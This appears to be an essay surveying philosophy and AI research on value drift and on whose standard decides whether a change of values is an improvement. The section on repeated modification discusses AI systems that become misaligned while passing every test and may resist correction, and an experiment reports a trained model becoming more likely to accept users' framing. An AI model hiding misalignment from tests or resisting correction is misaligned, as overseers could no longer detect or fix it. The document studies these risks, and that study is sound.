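Agents that had heard a persuasive argument did web research that was 56% longer and covered 16.3% more websites than that of agents given a neutral conversation. But on most measures they behaved much like agents that had heard nothing, so the neutral conversation stands out more than the persuasive one. The differences were broadly similar whether or not the agent had changed its position, and the combinations of personality and tactic that were most persuasive did not reliably produce the largest effects. These results offer little evidence that a new belief about geoengineering carried over into research on smoking.

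A further experiment gives better evidence of some carry-over. Jeong and colleagues wrote a position into the agents' context just before the task. Agents described as believing an unrelated claim made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents described as disbelieving it and 4.3 for a neutral group. The amount of evidence an agent collects before reaching a conclusion is arguably part of its standard of judgment. However, search counts don't show how the agents weighed what they found, and it is unclear why believing something irrelevant should make them search less.

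### Training a model on its own verdicts

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, come closest to testing the sceptic's claim, because they trained a model that both wrote and judged moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, argue about each one from the standpoint of five moral theories. The model wrote eight answers at a time, compared every pair in both orders, and chose the better argument. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of answer that won these comparisons. Since the model used the same weights to write and to judge, training also changed how it judged.

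| What the researchers measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Replies that accepted a user's framing of a personal problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables for which the model picked the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Pairs of arguments on which its preference changed with their order | 29.9% | 38.5% |
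| Pairs of arguments on which it had no settled preference | 33.5% | 47.3% |

On dilemmas, personal problems and fables, where the model gave verdicts or replies close to verdicts, its answers became firmer but not better. It was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story. The measure of framing relies on the model's own scoring, but scores from a larger model that was not involved in the training also rose, by 4.3 percentage points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will start from the nearest available premise, which is usually the user's.

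There is little sign that the trained model's values changed. It wrote "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, whichever moral theory it was arguing from. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that it had learned a way of speaking rather than a moral doctrine.

The figures on pairs of arguments bear directly on the model's standard of judgment. They come from 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments on 15 topics, with ratings from human readers. On the 6,433 pairs for which the model had a settled preference both before and after training, it agreed with the human readers 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after. This small difference probably doesn't hide many changes that cancel out. Its margin of error is very narrow, from −0.5 to +0.1 points, and if the researchers calculated that margin pair by pair, as seems likely, the model can have switched sides on only about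 1% or 2% of these pairs.

This comparison leaves out the pairs on which the model gained or lost a settled preference. The percentages imply that it lost one on about 3,500 pairs and gained one on about 1,500. It was therefore more often undecided, and the order in which the arguments were presented affected its judgments more. Where it kept a clear preference, it usually favoured the same argument as before. Training rewarded the model's answers and not its comparisons, so it did not encourage the model to judge consistently.

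The sceptic predicted, more specifically, that accepting a moral view makes an agent more demanding towards the other side. This experiment could not show that, because the model argued for all five theories equally. The researchers also did not have the old and new versions judge the same *moral* arguments from the training, where a growing preference for the word "must" would have been most visible. A direct test would train one copy of the model to argue for utilitarianism and another to argue against it, then have both judge new arguments with planted errors.

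A model that gives the same verdict when two options swap places is insensitive to a small change in how a question is asked. This does not establish confluence, because the model might still have learned different habits if it had been trained on the dilemmas in another order. The experiment had only one training run for each set-up, so it cannot show whether this would have happened.

### Does repeated modification favour misalignment?

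One round of training changed this model's answers only modestly. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have argued that many rounds are more dangerous because repeated modification tends to make an AI system *misaligned*, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. This can happen even if the system starts out aligned and the developers keep only the changes that seem to preserve its alignment.

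Suppose each modification has a 1% chance of turning an aligned system into a misaligned one that still passes every test. The chance that the system is aligned after many modifications then depends on how likely a modification is to turn a misaligned system back into an aligned one.

| Chance that a modification restores alignment | Chance of misalignment after 100 modifications | Chance in the long run |
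|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |

The argument therefore depends both on a large number of modifications and on losses of alignment being more likely than recoveries. One reason to expect such an imbalance is that many possible aims would let a system pass a given set of tests, but only a few of them are the intended ones, so a random change is more likely to lead away from the intended aims than towards them. Goal preservation could make recovery rarer still, since a misaligned system may resist correction. Unlike the drift that Tětek and colleagues studied in agents with imperfect reasoning, this kind can result from weak tests alone, even if the system does not choose its own modifications.

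De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show how a test can mislead. Anyone who used steadiness under reordering to measure sound moral judgment would have kept the trained model, even though it had become worse at interpreting fables and more likely to accept what users told it.

One objection is that modifications are not random, since developers can return to an earlier version, train every new version towards the same written principles, or add tests when the old ones fail. Each of these raises the chance of recovery, and in the table a 10% chance is enough to keep misalignment uncommon. Stroganov's models also had a strong tendency to recover, because their weights stayed the same while their prompts changed. Their failure to develop harmful aims is therefore poor evidence about systems that modify their weights.

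Goal preservation can also help developers. An aligned system would try to stay aligned, and it might detect a harmful modification that the tests had missed. But it would have to predict how the modification would affect it, and the models in Stroganov's study often could not determine whether changing a few sentences of their own instructions had made any difference.

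## Whose standard decides whether a change of values is an improvement?

Even an agent that could predict exactly how a change would affect its values would need a standard for deciding whether the change was good. Its standard may change along with its values, so it may judge the change differently before and after. When Anna became a vegetarian, she thought her values had improved. If she went back to eating meat ten years later, she might well think they had improved again. One could let the earlier self decide, or the later self, or give all of a person's selves a say, or look only at how the change came about. Each answer risks circularity, because the standard it relies on may itself have come from a change of values.

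### The young socialist and his later self

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document.

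Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. A smoker who has made a friend promise not to give him cigarettes may be unable to release the friend, because craving clouds his judgment. Parfit supposes that nothing clouds the husband's judgment. His wife can therefore think she is still bound only if, in some sense, he is not the man she made her promise to.

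Parfit finds such a sense in his view of personal identity. Two points in a life are *connected* to the extent that direct psychological links join them, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. They are *continuous* if a chain of such links joins them. A man who remembers nothing of a day twenty years ago can still be continuous with himself on that day, because on every day since he remembered the day before. If identity consists in these relations, a person survives much as a nation does. Historians can say that medieval England ended although there were English people before and after, and the wife can say that the young man she married no longer exists. Parfit claims that his view of identity makes her attitude more plausible, but not that her attitude follows from it.

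The best argument for letting the earlier self decide is that only the earlier self can judge a change before the change affects its judgment. If the later self always decided, nobody could protect an ideal from erosion, and Gandhi could not protect his from the pills.

Beck (1989) objects in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit's example breaks a principle he relies on. If successive selves are like different people, no self can bind another by a promise, yet the young man disposes of land that his later self will inherit. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, so she may no longer be bound by her younger self's promise. The husband has lost his socialism but presumably not all his memories, habits and projects, so he may keep some of his right to release her. Beck adds that if the husband's change of ideals amounts to death, she is now his widow, and the document allows only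 his wife to revoke it.

The document might survive these objections because its force comes from the law rather than a promise. But the law would then give the young man authority over the older man, and the example does not explain why it should.

It is also unclear which earlier self should have this authority. Suppose that at twelve the Russian looked forward to owning the estates and would have been appalled at the thought of giving them away. If the earlier self decides, the boy's view prevails over that of the young socialist he became. Parfit's young man says that his ideals are essential to him, but a bigot could say the same of his prejudices. In a version from 1984 that Beck quotes, the young man calls the older one his "corrupted later self", which assumes that the younger standard is the right one.

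The husband may also have learned something, for example that a neighbour gave away his land and the peasants lost it to moneylenders within two years. The young socialist might have revoked the document too if he had known this. A fairer rule would be to follow what the earlier self would have said with the later self's information, but his wife would find that much harder to apply than her promise.

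### Being glad afterwards

The later self has the advantage of knowing what the new life is like. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with a scenario in which all your friends have become vampires. They are delighted with their new lives and urge you to join them, but they say no human can understand what being a vampire is like. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and changes what they care about. Having a first child, fighting in a war and converting to a religion can all be transformative.

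Paul finds it suspect to rely only on the testimony of people who have become vampires, because their preferences are now those of vampires. In *Whose Preferences?*, she argues that the selves before and after such a change can be incommensurable, meaning that they share no higher-order preference that could settle their conflict. She recommends that people decide by whether they want to discover who they will become. *Choosing to be changed* objects that a choice made only on this basis neglects a person's moral reasons and her practical identity, roughly the commitments by which she understands who she is. Someone might be curious about what it is like to be ruthless, for example, without that being a good reason to find out.

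The later self's approval is not always good evidence that a change was an improvement. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines the common inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". The inference seems sound when Harman uses it to decide to stay at home and finish a paper. It fails when applied to a drug that would make her harm herself through terrible choices while feeling glad that she had taken it. Similarly, a victim of brainwashing may sincerely approve of what happened to her, but the brainwashing produced her approval.

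Harman suggests that the inference might seem to rest on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It says that if a person reasonably believes she will later have a reasonable preference for something, and will then be no worse placed to know or evaluate the facts, she should have that preference now. The condition about her later position excludes the drug case, but someone has to decide whether a later position is worse. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She now likes her tendency to challenge authority and does not mind her laziness. The army would make her tough and respectful, and she would be glad of it. Harman denies that this is a good reason to enlist. A soldier might reply that civilians are badly placed to appreciate discipline, and a civilian might say the same of soldiers and independence, but each would be relying on the standard in dispute.

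Even reasonable approval may not favour one choice over another. Harman describes a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She would love the child and be glad that she had him, but if she waited, she would be glad of that too. If she inferred what she should do from what she would later be glad she had done, she would conclude both that she should have the baby now and that she should wait.

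The same difficulty affects public policy. A *nudge* is a way of presenting options that steers people's choices without removing any options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed judging nudges by whether they benefit people "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with either choice. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, addresses an earlier version of their concern, that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

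### Counting every self

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise, which he summarises in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the collective until another self takes over. It should give some weight to future selves' values because its decisions affect them, and to past selves' values if it benefits from sacrifices they made. It may perhaps give its own values a little extra weight.

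Suppose Anna is deciding whether to adopt a child, and each of her selves can score the two lives from 0 to 10.

| | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 2 | 8 |
| Present self | 4 | 6 |
| Future self | 9 | 6 |

The future self that gives adoption a 9 will exist only if Anna adopts, because becoming a parent changes her values. If she does not adopt, her values will stay the same and she will give her life a 6. To compare the options, she multiplies each score by the weight of the self that gives it and adds up the results.

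| Weight of past, present and future self | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

Her decision changes three times as the weights change, although every score stays the same. If her past self has no weight, she should adopt as long as her future self has more than 40% of the weight. If her past self has 20%, perhaps because she spent years saving for a different life, her future self needs more than 56%.

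Pettigrew accepts that a person's duties to her other selves do not fix the weights exactly, so it can be rational for someone to adopt a child she does not currently want. But the present self has to choose the weights, and its view of what it owes the others may change along with its values. As a parent, Anna might feel that she owes little to a past self whose plans she has abandoned. The calculation also assumes that a score of 9 means the same to every self. Someone who thinks there is no common scale for comparing the selves would deny this.

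Brainwashing also remains a problem. Suppose a cult could make Anna love a life of chanting. Her present self gives that life a 1, but her future self would give it a 10. If her future self gets 60% of the weight and her present self gets 40%, the life of chanting scores 6.4, while her current life scores 6.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a possible solution, *preference-affecting* views, which hold that it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but not good in itself to create new preferences and satisfy those. On such views, Anna's later enthusiasm does not count in favor of joining the cult. But a parent's new love would not seem to count in favor of adoption either, so Anna would have to follow her present wish to remain childless. To count the love of a child but not the love of chanting, we need some difference between them, and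 an obvious one is how they came about.

### Aspiration and manipulation

In Nora Ammann's example, Daniel once fell asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something valuable in jazz. He listens attentively for several weeks, struggles at first, and eventually comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both acquired the same value, so any difference in how we judge the two changes must come from how they happened.

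Daniel is an aspirant in Callard's sense, and she thinks aspiration can be rational. His old values cannot fully justify his efforts, and he does not yet have the new ones. He acts on a partial understanding that he expects to improve, so neither his old standard nor his new one has to settle the matter alone. But a partial understanding can be mistaken, and a recruit who senses a deep truth in the cult's teaching may feel just as Daniel does.

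Ammann calls changes like Daniel's *legitimate* and changes like Elsa's *illegitimate*. For her, legitimacy depends on how the new value came about, not on whether it is good, much as an election can be legitimate whoever wins. She suggests that the more a person directs a change herself and can slow, stop or redirect it, the more legitimate it is. Her intermediate case is Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm supplies a stream of videos. Nobody coerces Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and the company's economic interests shape what the algorithm recommends.

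A reader objected that some good changes cannot be interrupted safely, and compared them to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. For example, Anna could freely choose to become a parent and have no acceptable way back. Ammann replied that the objection had force. She accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out a good change, such as pressing a button that makes everyone peaceful, but she thinks that abandoning it would risk much worse. She also doesn't want to prevent all change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, her workshop abstract, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor obstruct legitimate ones.

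Ammann distinguishes between replacing a value, developing a new one alongside it and refining it, but this distinction is less help in deciding which changes are improvements. The Russian's change of heart could fit any of the three descriptions. His younger self would say that he replaced justice with comfort. His older self might say that he refined his concern for the peasants after learning that they do better under a landlord who can afford seed and tools, or that he developed a new concern for his children, who hope to inherit. If his ideals faded, none of the three fits, because no new value appeared. Ammann does not claim that her list is complete.

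Asking how the Russian changed may be more informative. He directed the change if he worked on the estate for years, talked to the peasants and kept testing his old ideals against what he saw, but he had less control over it if he stopped reading about their poverty because it made him uncomfortable. Still, a good process does not guarantee good values, because someone could also reason her way freely and gradually to cruelty.

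The process view comes closer than the others to escaping circularity, but a person's standard for fair persuasion can change along with the values it is supposed to protect. Elsa's earlier and later selves can agree that the cult gave her drugs and locked the doors. They may still disagree about whether this was manipulation, since the later Elsa may regard the drugs as a sacrament. Similarly, after her conversion Anna may see a campaigner's film of crowded sheds as information and a farmer's film of contented hens as propaganda.

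### When someone no longer understands an old value

A person with dementia can lose a value without having any reason to abandon it. Franklin-Hall describes Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and is reasonably content in a care home. He walks around its common areas half-undressed and has hardly any privacy. He does not seem to mind, but his children know that he used to consider propriety and privacy essential to living with dignity. Ms. Bell, who still lives at home, has been happily giving away heirlooms that she once cared a great deal about keeping in the family. When her daughter reminds her of this, she tends to joke and change the subject.

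According to what Franklin-Hall calls the Presentist Model, a person's former values no longer affect what is good for her. Rebecca Dresser, for example, thinks it makes no sense to say that dignity and privacy matter to the well-being of many people whose mental abilities have severely declined. On the Status Model, only a person's present outlook has authority as long as she can still form attitudes of the right kind. For Ronald Dworkin, these are views about what makes one's life as a whole go well. He thinks that when a person can no longer form such views, others should look back to the ones she used to have. Agnieszka Jaworska sets a lower threshold. She first argued that a person need only value particular things and be able to say something about why they are worthwhile, and later that caring about them is enough.

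Franklin-Hall prefers a Revision Model that considers each value separately. A person has revised an old value only if he can still understand what he used to value and why, so that he is answerable for no longer holding it. Otherwise the old value remains his last authentic verdict. If Mr. Amato can no longer grasp why privacy mattered to him, having none may still be bad for him, even though he enjoys the group activities he cares about now. Ms. Bell's jokes are harder to interpret, because she may understand her old attachment and find it a little silly, or she may be unable to follow what her daughter is saying.

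This model supports a different verdict on the Russian from his wife's. He can explain his old socialism and why he gave it up, so he has revised it, and his former ideals no longer help determine what is good for him. His wife could still have reasons to refuse, since she made a promise and the peasants need land.

Paul considers the more extreme case of Mrs. Black, who, before her dementia, wanted no life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognise her friends and family. Now she cannot recognise them, but she is happy and wants the treatment. Paul argues that there is no fact about what Mrs. Black prefers apart from what each of her selves prefers, so her family should not treat her old instructions as a guide to what she "really" wants. Under Franklin-Hall's model, her family would consider whether she can still understand why she once wanted to refuse treatment. Franklin-Hall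 concentrates on less dramatic cases, though, because he thinks that questions of life and death can distort the analysis.

His test is useful for healthy people too. Someone who gave up a cause after reconsidering it has revised her values, but someone who has forgotten why it mattered has not. People may think they understand a view they have rejected when they remember only a caricature of it. We could check by asking them to explain it to somebody who still holds it. Passing would show that they have revised the value, but not that they were right to.

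### Is value drift a problem at all?

Contributors to online forums about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have disagreed about whether value drift is worth preventing. One argues that it is, because people will probably do the most good mid-career, when they have the most expertise, and those who lose interest earlier will never make most of their potential contribution.

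Another writer thinks worrying about value drift is a confused attachment to how things are now. He argues that people who truly care about altruism will keep choosing it until the world changes enough to give them a reason to stop, and that their present values came from circumstances that could have been different. A critic replied that every value has a cause, so if this were a reason not to protect our present values, it would be a reason not to protect any. The critic added that deciding which values deserve protection also requires a value judgment. The writer answered that he was only describing how minds adapt, not telling anyone what to do, but in that case his description gives nobody a reason to welcome drift.

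A third contributor worried that living in the San Francisco Bay Area was making her care less about extreme differences in wealth, because she saw them so often that they no longer made her as angry. She had not reasoned her way to this change. The sceptic about drift replied that her values had probably not changed, or she would not be worried. By this reasoning, someone who had stopped caring entirely would have nothing to worry about, although that is the outcome she feared. Her case is also hard to judge by Ammann's criterion, because nobody manipulated her and she could have moved away, but she was not directing the change.

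One contributor expects value drift among effective altruists to be mostly bad because people with unusual values tend to drift back towards common ones. By the same reasoning, drift would be good for people whose values are worse than average. Another contributor points out that everyone who joined the movement had drifted away from earlier values.

The two sides could agree to resist changes that come from head injuries or propaganda while remaining open to good arguments, but it can be hard to tell which kind of change has occurred. One contributor thinks that people rarely change their values by reflecting on them, and that most apparent cases come from propaganda or from unconsciously adopting high-status opinions. If he is right, people have as much reason to be suspicious of how they became altruists as of how they might stop being altruists. Another participant would count a change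 as drift only if it moves someone away from their idealized values, which are the values they would hold after reflection under good conditions. Using this definition requires some way of working out what those values are.

### Does it matter whether there are moral facts?

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On this view, a change of values is an improvement if it brings a person closer to the truth, whether or not their earlier or later self approves of it. If the young Russian thinks he ought to give the land away and the older one thinks he ought to keep it, in the same circumstances, they cannot both be right. Realism gives people a reason to want their values to change if those values are mistaken. It also makes it more troubling if people's views depend on the order in which they hear arguments, because if two people hear the same arguments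 and end up with contradictory views, at least one of them is wrong.

But they cannot learn which one from realism. Anna has only her current judgment to assess whether a change brought her closer to the truth, and the change may have affected that judgment. She can look for errors of fact or logic and consult people whose views have changed in other ways, but an anti-realist could do the same.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think or care about. They have to judge improvement from some point of view, but they do not have to treat all changes as equally good. Anna can reject the cult's offer because she cares about things that accepting it would make her neglect. The person she would have become could condemn her refusal. An anti-realist could say that one of them had made some other kind of mistake, but not that either had missed an independent moral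 fact.

Subjectivists think that people's reasons depend on what they desire, so for them the dispute between selves becomes a question of whose desires count. Parfit objected that subjectivism cannot explain why reasons people will have only in the future should carry weight now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right, because future reasons do sometimes have authority in present decisions. Some subjectivists hold that only present desires are fundamental sources of reasons. On this view, if Anna would come to love a child she adopted, that future love can give her a reason to adopt only if something she wants now makes it matter to her.

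## Procedures for reflecting without being captured by the order

Even people who think that all reasons depend on desires usually accept that someone can be wrong about what to want. They can explain such mistakes by appealing to a person's *idealized values*, which *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (Gloor, 2022) describes as what that person would value if perfectly wise and informed. An anti-realist can then treat moral persuasion as a kind of discovery. When Anna became a vegetarian, she may have learned what she would value on reflection, much as she might learn that a box is empty. In that case, her change of mind was an insight rather than a failure to preserve her goals.

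This explanation assumes that good reflection would lead her to one set of values. If hearing the farmer first would have led her to the opposite values, her conversion revealed only one of the outcomes reflection could have produced.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines a theory that relies on this assumption. According to the theory, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have a certain attitude towards it, such as desire or approval, after some process of idealization. A realist could agree that an ideally informed person would approve of what is valuable, but would say that she approves because it is already valuable.

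Idealization has to resolve conflicts between beliefs as well as correct factual errors. In one of Carlsmith's simpler examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and does not know that it is an unconscious robot built by aliens. If he knew, he would stop caring. Giovanni's case is harder. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and he could know every fact about suits and children without knowing which.

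### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for using idealized values. It describes a goal for a superintelligent AI that would not depend on its programmers having the right moral principles. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

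Yudkowsky uses *volition* for what a person wants in this extended sense. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is to have box B. Suppose Fred also plans to kill Steve, and tells himself he must stop Steve from hurting people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

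Three quantities describe how far one can trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is its unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Order-dependence would appear as spread. If Anna would condemn eggs after hearing the arguments in some orders but approve of eggs after hearing them in others, her extrapolated view includes both answers.

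When there is too much spread or muddle, Yudkowsky's AI should leave the question open for people to decide, ask a programmer, or shut itself down safely rather than guess. He also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

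Yudkowsky expects many disagreements between people to shrink under extrapolation, because they come from factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. If the remaining wishes still conflict, he would let the AI extrapolate to a different distance or try one other order of the calculation's steps. If that also fails, the AI should stop, because humanity does not seem to want anything in the relevant sense. He limits the alternatives because someone who tries enough procedures can pick the one whose answer they like.

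The order in which an AI combines and extrapolates people's wishes could matter as much as the order of arguments. The LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that agreement becomes harder to find the further one extrapolates, and a commenter proposed combining people's present wishes first and extrapolating the result. Suppose reflection tends to turn a leaning into a firm conviction, and one person leans strongly towards a policy while another leans slightly against it. If the AI combines their views first, it gets a mild leaning in favour, which extrapolation then turns into a firm conviction. If it extrapolates first, it gets two opposite convictions that cancel out.

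Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each optimal by its own criterion, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. He notes that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also change the future. His view is reasonable if people would be content with any of the endpoints. But an endpoint that is optimal by its own criterion could still be terrible by everyone's current criteria, so someone has to check it against those too.

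### Who chooses the idealization?

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik asks what should happen if the order in which material is presented affects the result of reflection. One could present it in every possible order, but he thinks the results would almost inevitably differ. It is also unclear which experiences count as reflection. Reading moral philosophy presumably does and brain damage presumably does not, but people may disagree about psychedelic mushrooms or a stirring sermon. A person could try to settle this by asking what her idealized self would think about idealization, but she would first have to choose a procedure for idealizing herself, which leads to an infinite regress. Tomasik points out that for any moral view, "adopt this view" is itself a possible procedure.

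He considers trying many starting points and methods to see which final views are most common. But the result depends on which minds one starts with. Arbitrary minds might lead to about as many final views that favor increasing suffering as reducing it, while the kinds of minds evolution tends to produce should lead mostly to views that favor reducing it.

Stuart Armstrong argues that there may be no hidden answer to find. He thinks it is a mistake to ask for the true values of the Americans whose answers about communist reporters depended on which question came first. He compares this to asking whether Argentina *really* won the 1986 World Cup, in which a handball that the referee missed helped the team through its quarter-final. Most of these people probably had some attachment to both press freedom and their own country, and the first question drew their attention to one of these. Their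 values were *underdefined*, meaning that nothing about these people determined which answer was right for them.

Armstrong argues that making underdefined values precise requires further value choices. For example, someone has to decide whether the things people want when drunk belong among their true values, and will probably decide this while sober. Underdefined values also leave people open to manipulation, because if chance events determine what people come to value, a powerful AI could arrange those events.

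Carlsmith looks for a privileged procedure and finds problems with each one he considers. One option is to require that a person have full information. A being that knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. Galaxy Joe cannot explain why to the present Joe, who would rather have happy puppies. Full information might also lead to different values depending on the order in which a person acquired it, and it would not settle which belief Giovanni should give up.

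We could instead use the procedure that a person currently favours. But she may be torn between several, and this approach does not allow her to be mistaken about the one she prefers. If we use the procedure she would favour after idealization, we return to Tomasik's regress.

Requiring people to approve of a procedure after they go through it does not help much, because brainwashed people can approve of their brainwashing too. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay hoped to avoid this problem with small steps, where each version of a person approves the next. This would rule out a sudden leap to galaxy Joe, but it would not have stopped Gandhi, who approved of every pill before he took it.

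Carlsmith concludes that people must create their values partly by choosing, and cannot leave the whole task to a hypothetical self. He still thinks hypothetical selves are useful. For example, if hardly any version of him that he could take seriously would want to torture cats, then torturing cats would be a mistake for him, even if those versions disagree about other things, such as patterns of light.

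### Pitfalls and judgment calls

Gloor accepts much of this and asks how far a person should still defer to reflection. He distinguishes a person's *reflection environment* (the resources available to her) from her *reflection strategy* (how she uses them). His preferred environment is a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser that tries not to favour any values. A person there could simulate herself, for example to see what she would value if she had read the philosopher Peter Singer after LessWrong instead of before.

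Some dangers in such a place are *pitfalls*, which a careful person could in principle avoid. Someone might spend centuries in simulated pleasures and forget why she came. An attacker might simulate her reflection to learn how to influence it. She might meet an argument that exploits a quirk of the human mind, or an experience that does the same, such as a sweet so delicious that people give up all their other values to eat more.

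Other influences involve *judgment calls*, where every option affects the result. If she reflects alone, loneliness may distort her thinking, but if she brings friends, she may adopt views that please them. She has to decide whether to enhance her mind, and whether she would trust the person she became. If the outside world is paused, with nobody to rescue, she may be less drawn to a life spent solving urgent problems. She also has to hear the arguments in some order.

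A person reflecting on her values can protect the convictions she already has (a *conservative* strategy) or learn as much as she can before forming any (an *open-minded* strategy). Gloor thinks both extremes are unwise for almost everyone, because someone who is completely conservative gains nothing from reflecting and someone who stays open-minded forever never reaches a conclusion. He also doubts that waiting is always the more cautious choice. A person who puts off moral questions still has to decide how to set up her reflection, and she may have better judgment about familiar moral problems than about experiments in virtual reality.

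A commenter asked how he could form a conviction when a persuasive argument might later change his mind, unless he stopped himself from hearing it. Gloor replied that having a conviction is closer to being very confident that one will not change one's mind, which leaves room for unlikely changes through a process one endorses. This makes convictions less rigid, but the order in which people hear arguments still matters. They may judge later arguments by a conviction they formed early or, if they wait to form one, be persuaded by whichever argument they hear last.

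Gloor calls a person's values underdefined if slightly different runs of her reflection would leave her confidently holding very different views. He does not consider this a problem in itself, since she may not mind which view she ends up with, but it becomes one if she would have reflected differently had she known this.

### Three arguments in six orders

Running the same reflection in different orders would reveal such a problem. Suppose Anna is undecided about whether buying eggs is wrong, and can have six identical copies of herself each hear three arguments in a different order. Argument A is about the suffering of hens, and argument C is about hatcheries that kill male chicks. Each adds 1 to the log-odds that buying eggs is wrong. Argument B, a strong reply from the farmer, subtracts 2.5. Each copy halves the weight of any argument that goes against her current view.

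| Order | Log-odds that buying eggs is wrong | Final credence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 → +1 → −0.25 → +0.25 | 56% | wrong |
| A, C, B | 0 → +1 → +2 → +0.75 | 68% | wrong |
| C, A, B | 0 → +1 → +2 → +0.75 | 68% | wrong |
| C, B, A | 0 → +1 → −0.25 → +0.25 | 56% | wrong |
| B, A, C | 0 → −2.5 → −2 → −1.5 | 18% | not wrong |
| B, C, A | 0 → −2.5 → −2 → −1.5 | 18% | not wrong |

Four copies condemn the eggs and two do not. Because the copies were identical and followed a fixed rule, Anna can infer that the order made the difference. Only the two dissenting copies heard the farmer first, so she also knows where to look for the cause.

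Anna should not infer that the majority is probably right. At full weight, the arguments add up to −0.5, a credence of about 38%, so she would have sided with the minority if she had treated both sides alike. The majority arose because two of the three arguments are against eggs, so a copy is more likely to hear one of those first. Combining A and C into a single argument worth +2 would have left only two orders and a vote of one to one.

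Real people and language models are less predictable than these copies. If each copy had decided by tossing a coin, the six would have split four to two, in either direction, 47% of the time. So Anna would need to repeat each order several times and check whether copies who heard the same order agreed with one another more than with copies who heard a different order.

The number of orders also grows quickly with the number of arguments. Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so she could test only a sample. If 5% of all orders led to a different verdict, a random sample of sixty would include at least one of those orders about 95% of the time, but she could easily miss rarer exceptions.

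Agreement between all the copies would show less than it seems to. If one of the arguments worked like Gloor's irresistible sweet, every copy would end up persuaded by it, whatever the order. The test also gives each copy the same list of arguments, whereas in ordinary life the first argument a person accepts affects which others she looks for. The copies would also share any prejudice Anna had before she began.

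A split vote can still be useful. If all six copies condemned crowded sheds and disagreed only about eggs from good farms, Anna could act on the verdict they shared without worrying about the order of these three arguments. She could follow Yudkowsky's advice and leave her options open about the eggs.

She would also want to know why the copies disagree. They may have reasoned badly, as they did here by discounting the other side, or her values may be underdefined, for example if she could reach more than one reflective equilibrium. She could ask the copies to exchange their written reasons, without their verdicts, and then weigh all the reasons again. Poor reasoning would be the more likely explanation if they then agreed. If they still disagreed, her values might be underdefined, although all six copies could also be too attached to their conclusions to weigh the reasons fairly.

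### Restarting from a saved state

An agent that cannot run six copies at once might save its state, hear the arguments, then restore that state and hear them in another order. Tomasik compares moral development to sledding on fresh snow, where the first tracks make it hard to carve new ones, and notes that an artificial brain could be reset. Resetting a language model is easy unless its weights have changed, in which case it requires a copy of the old weights.

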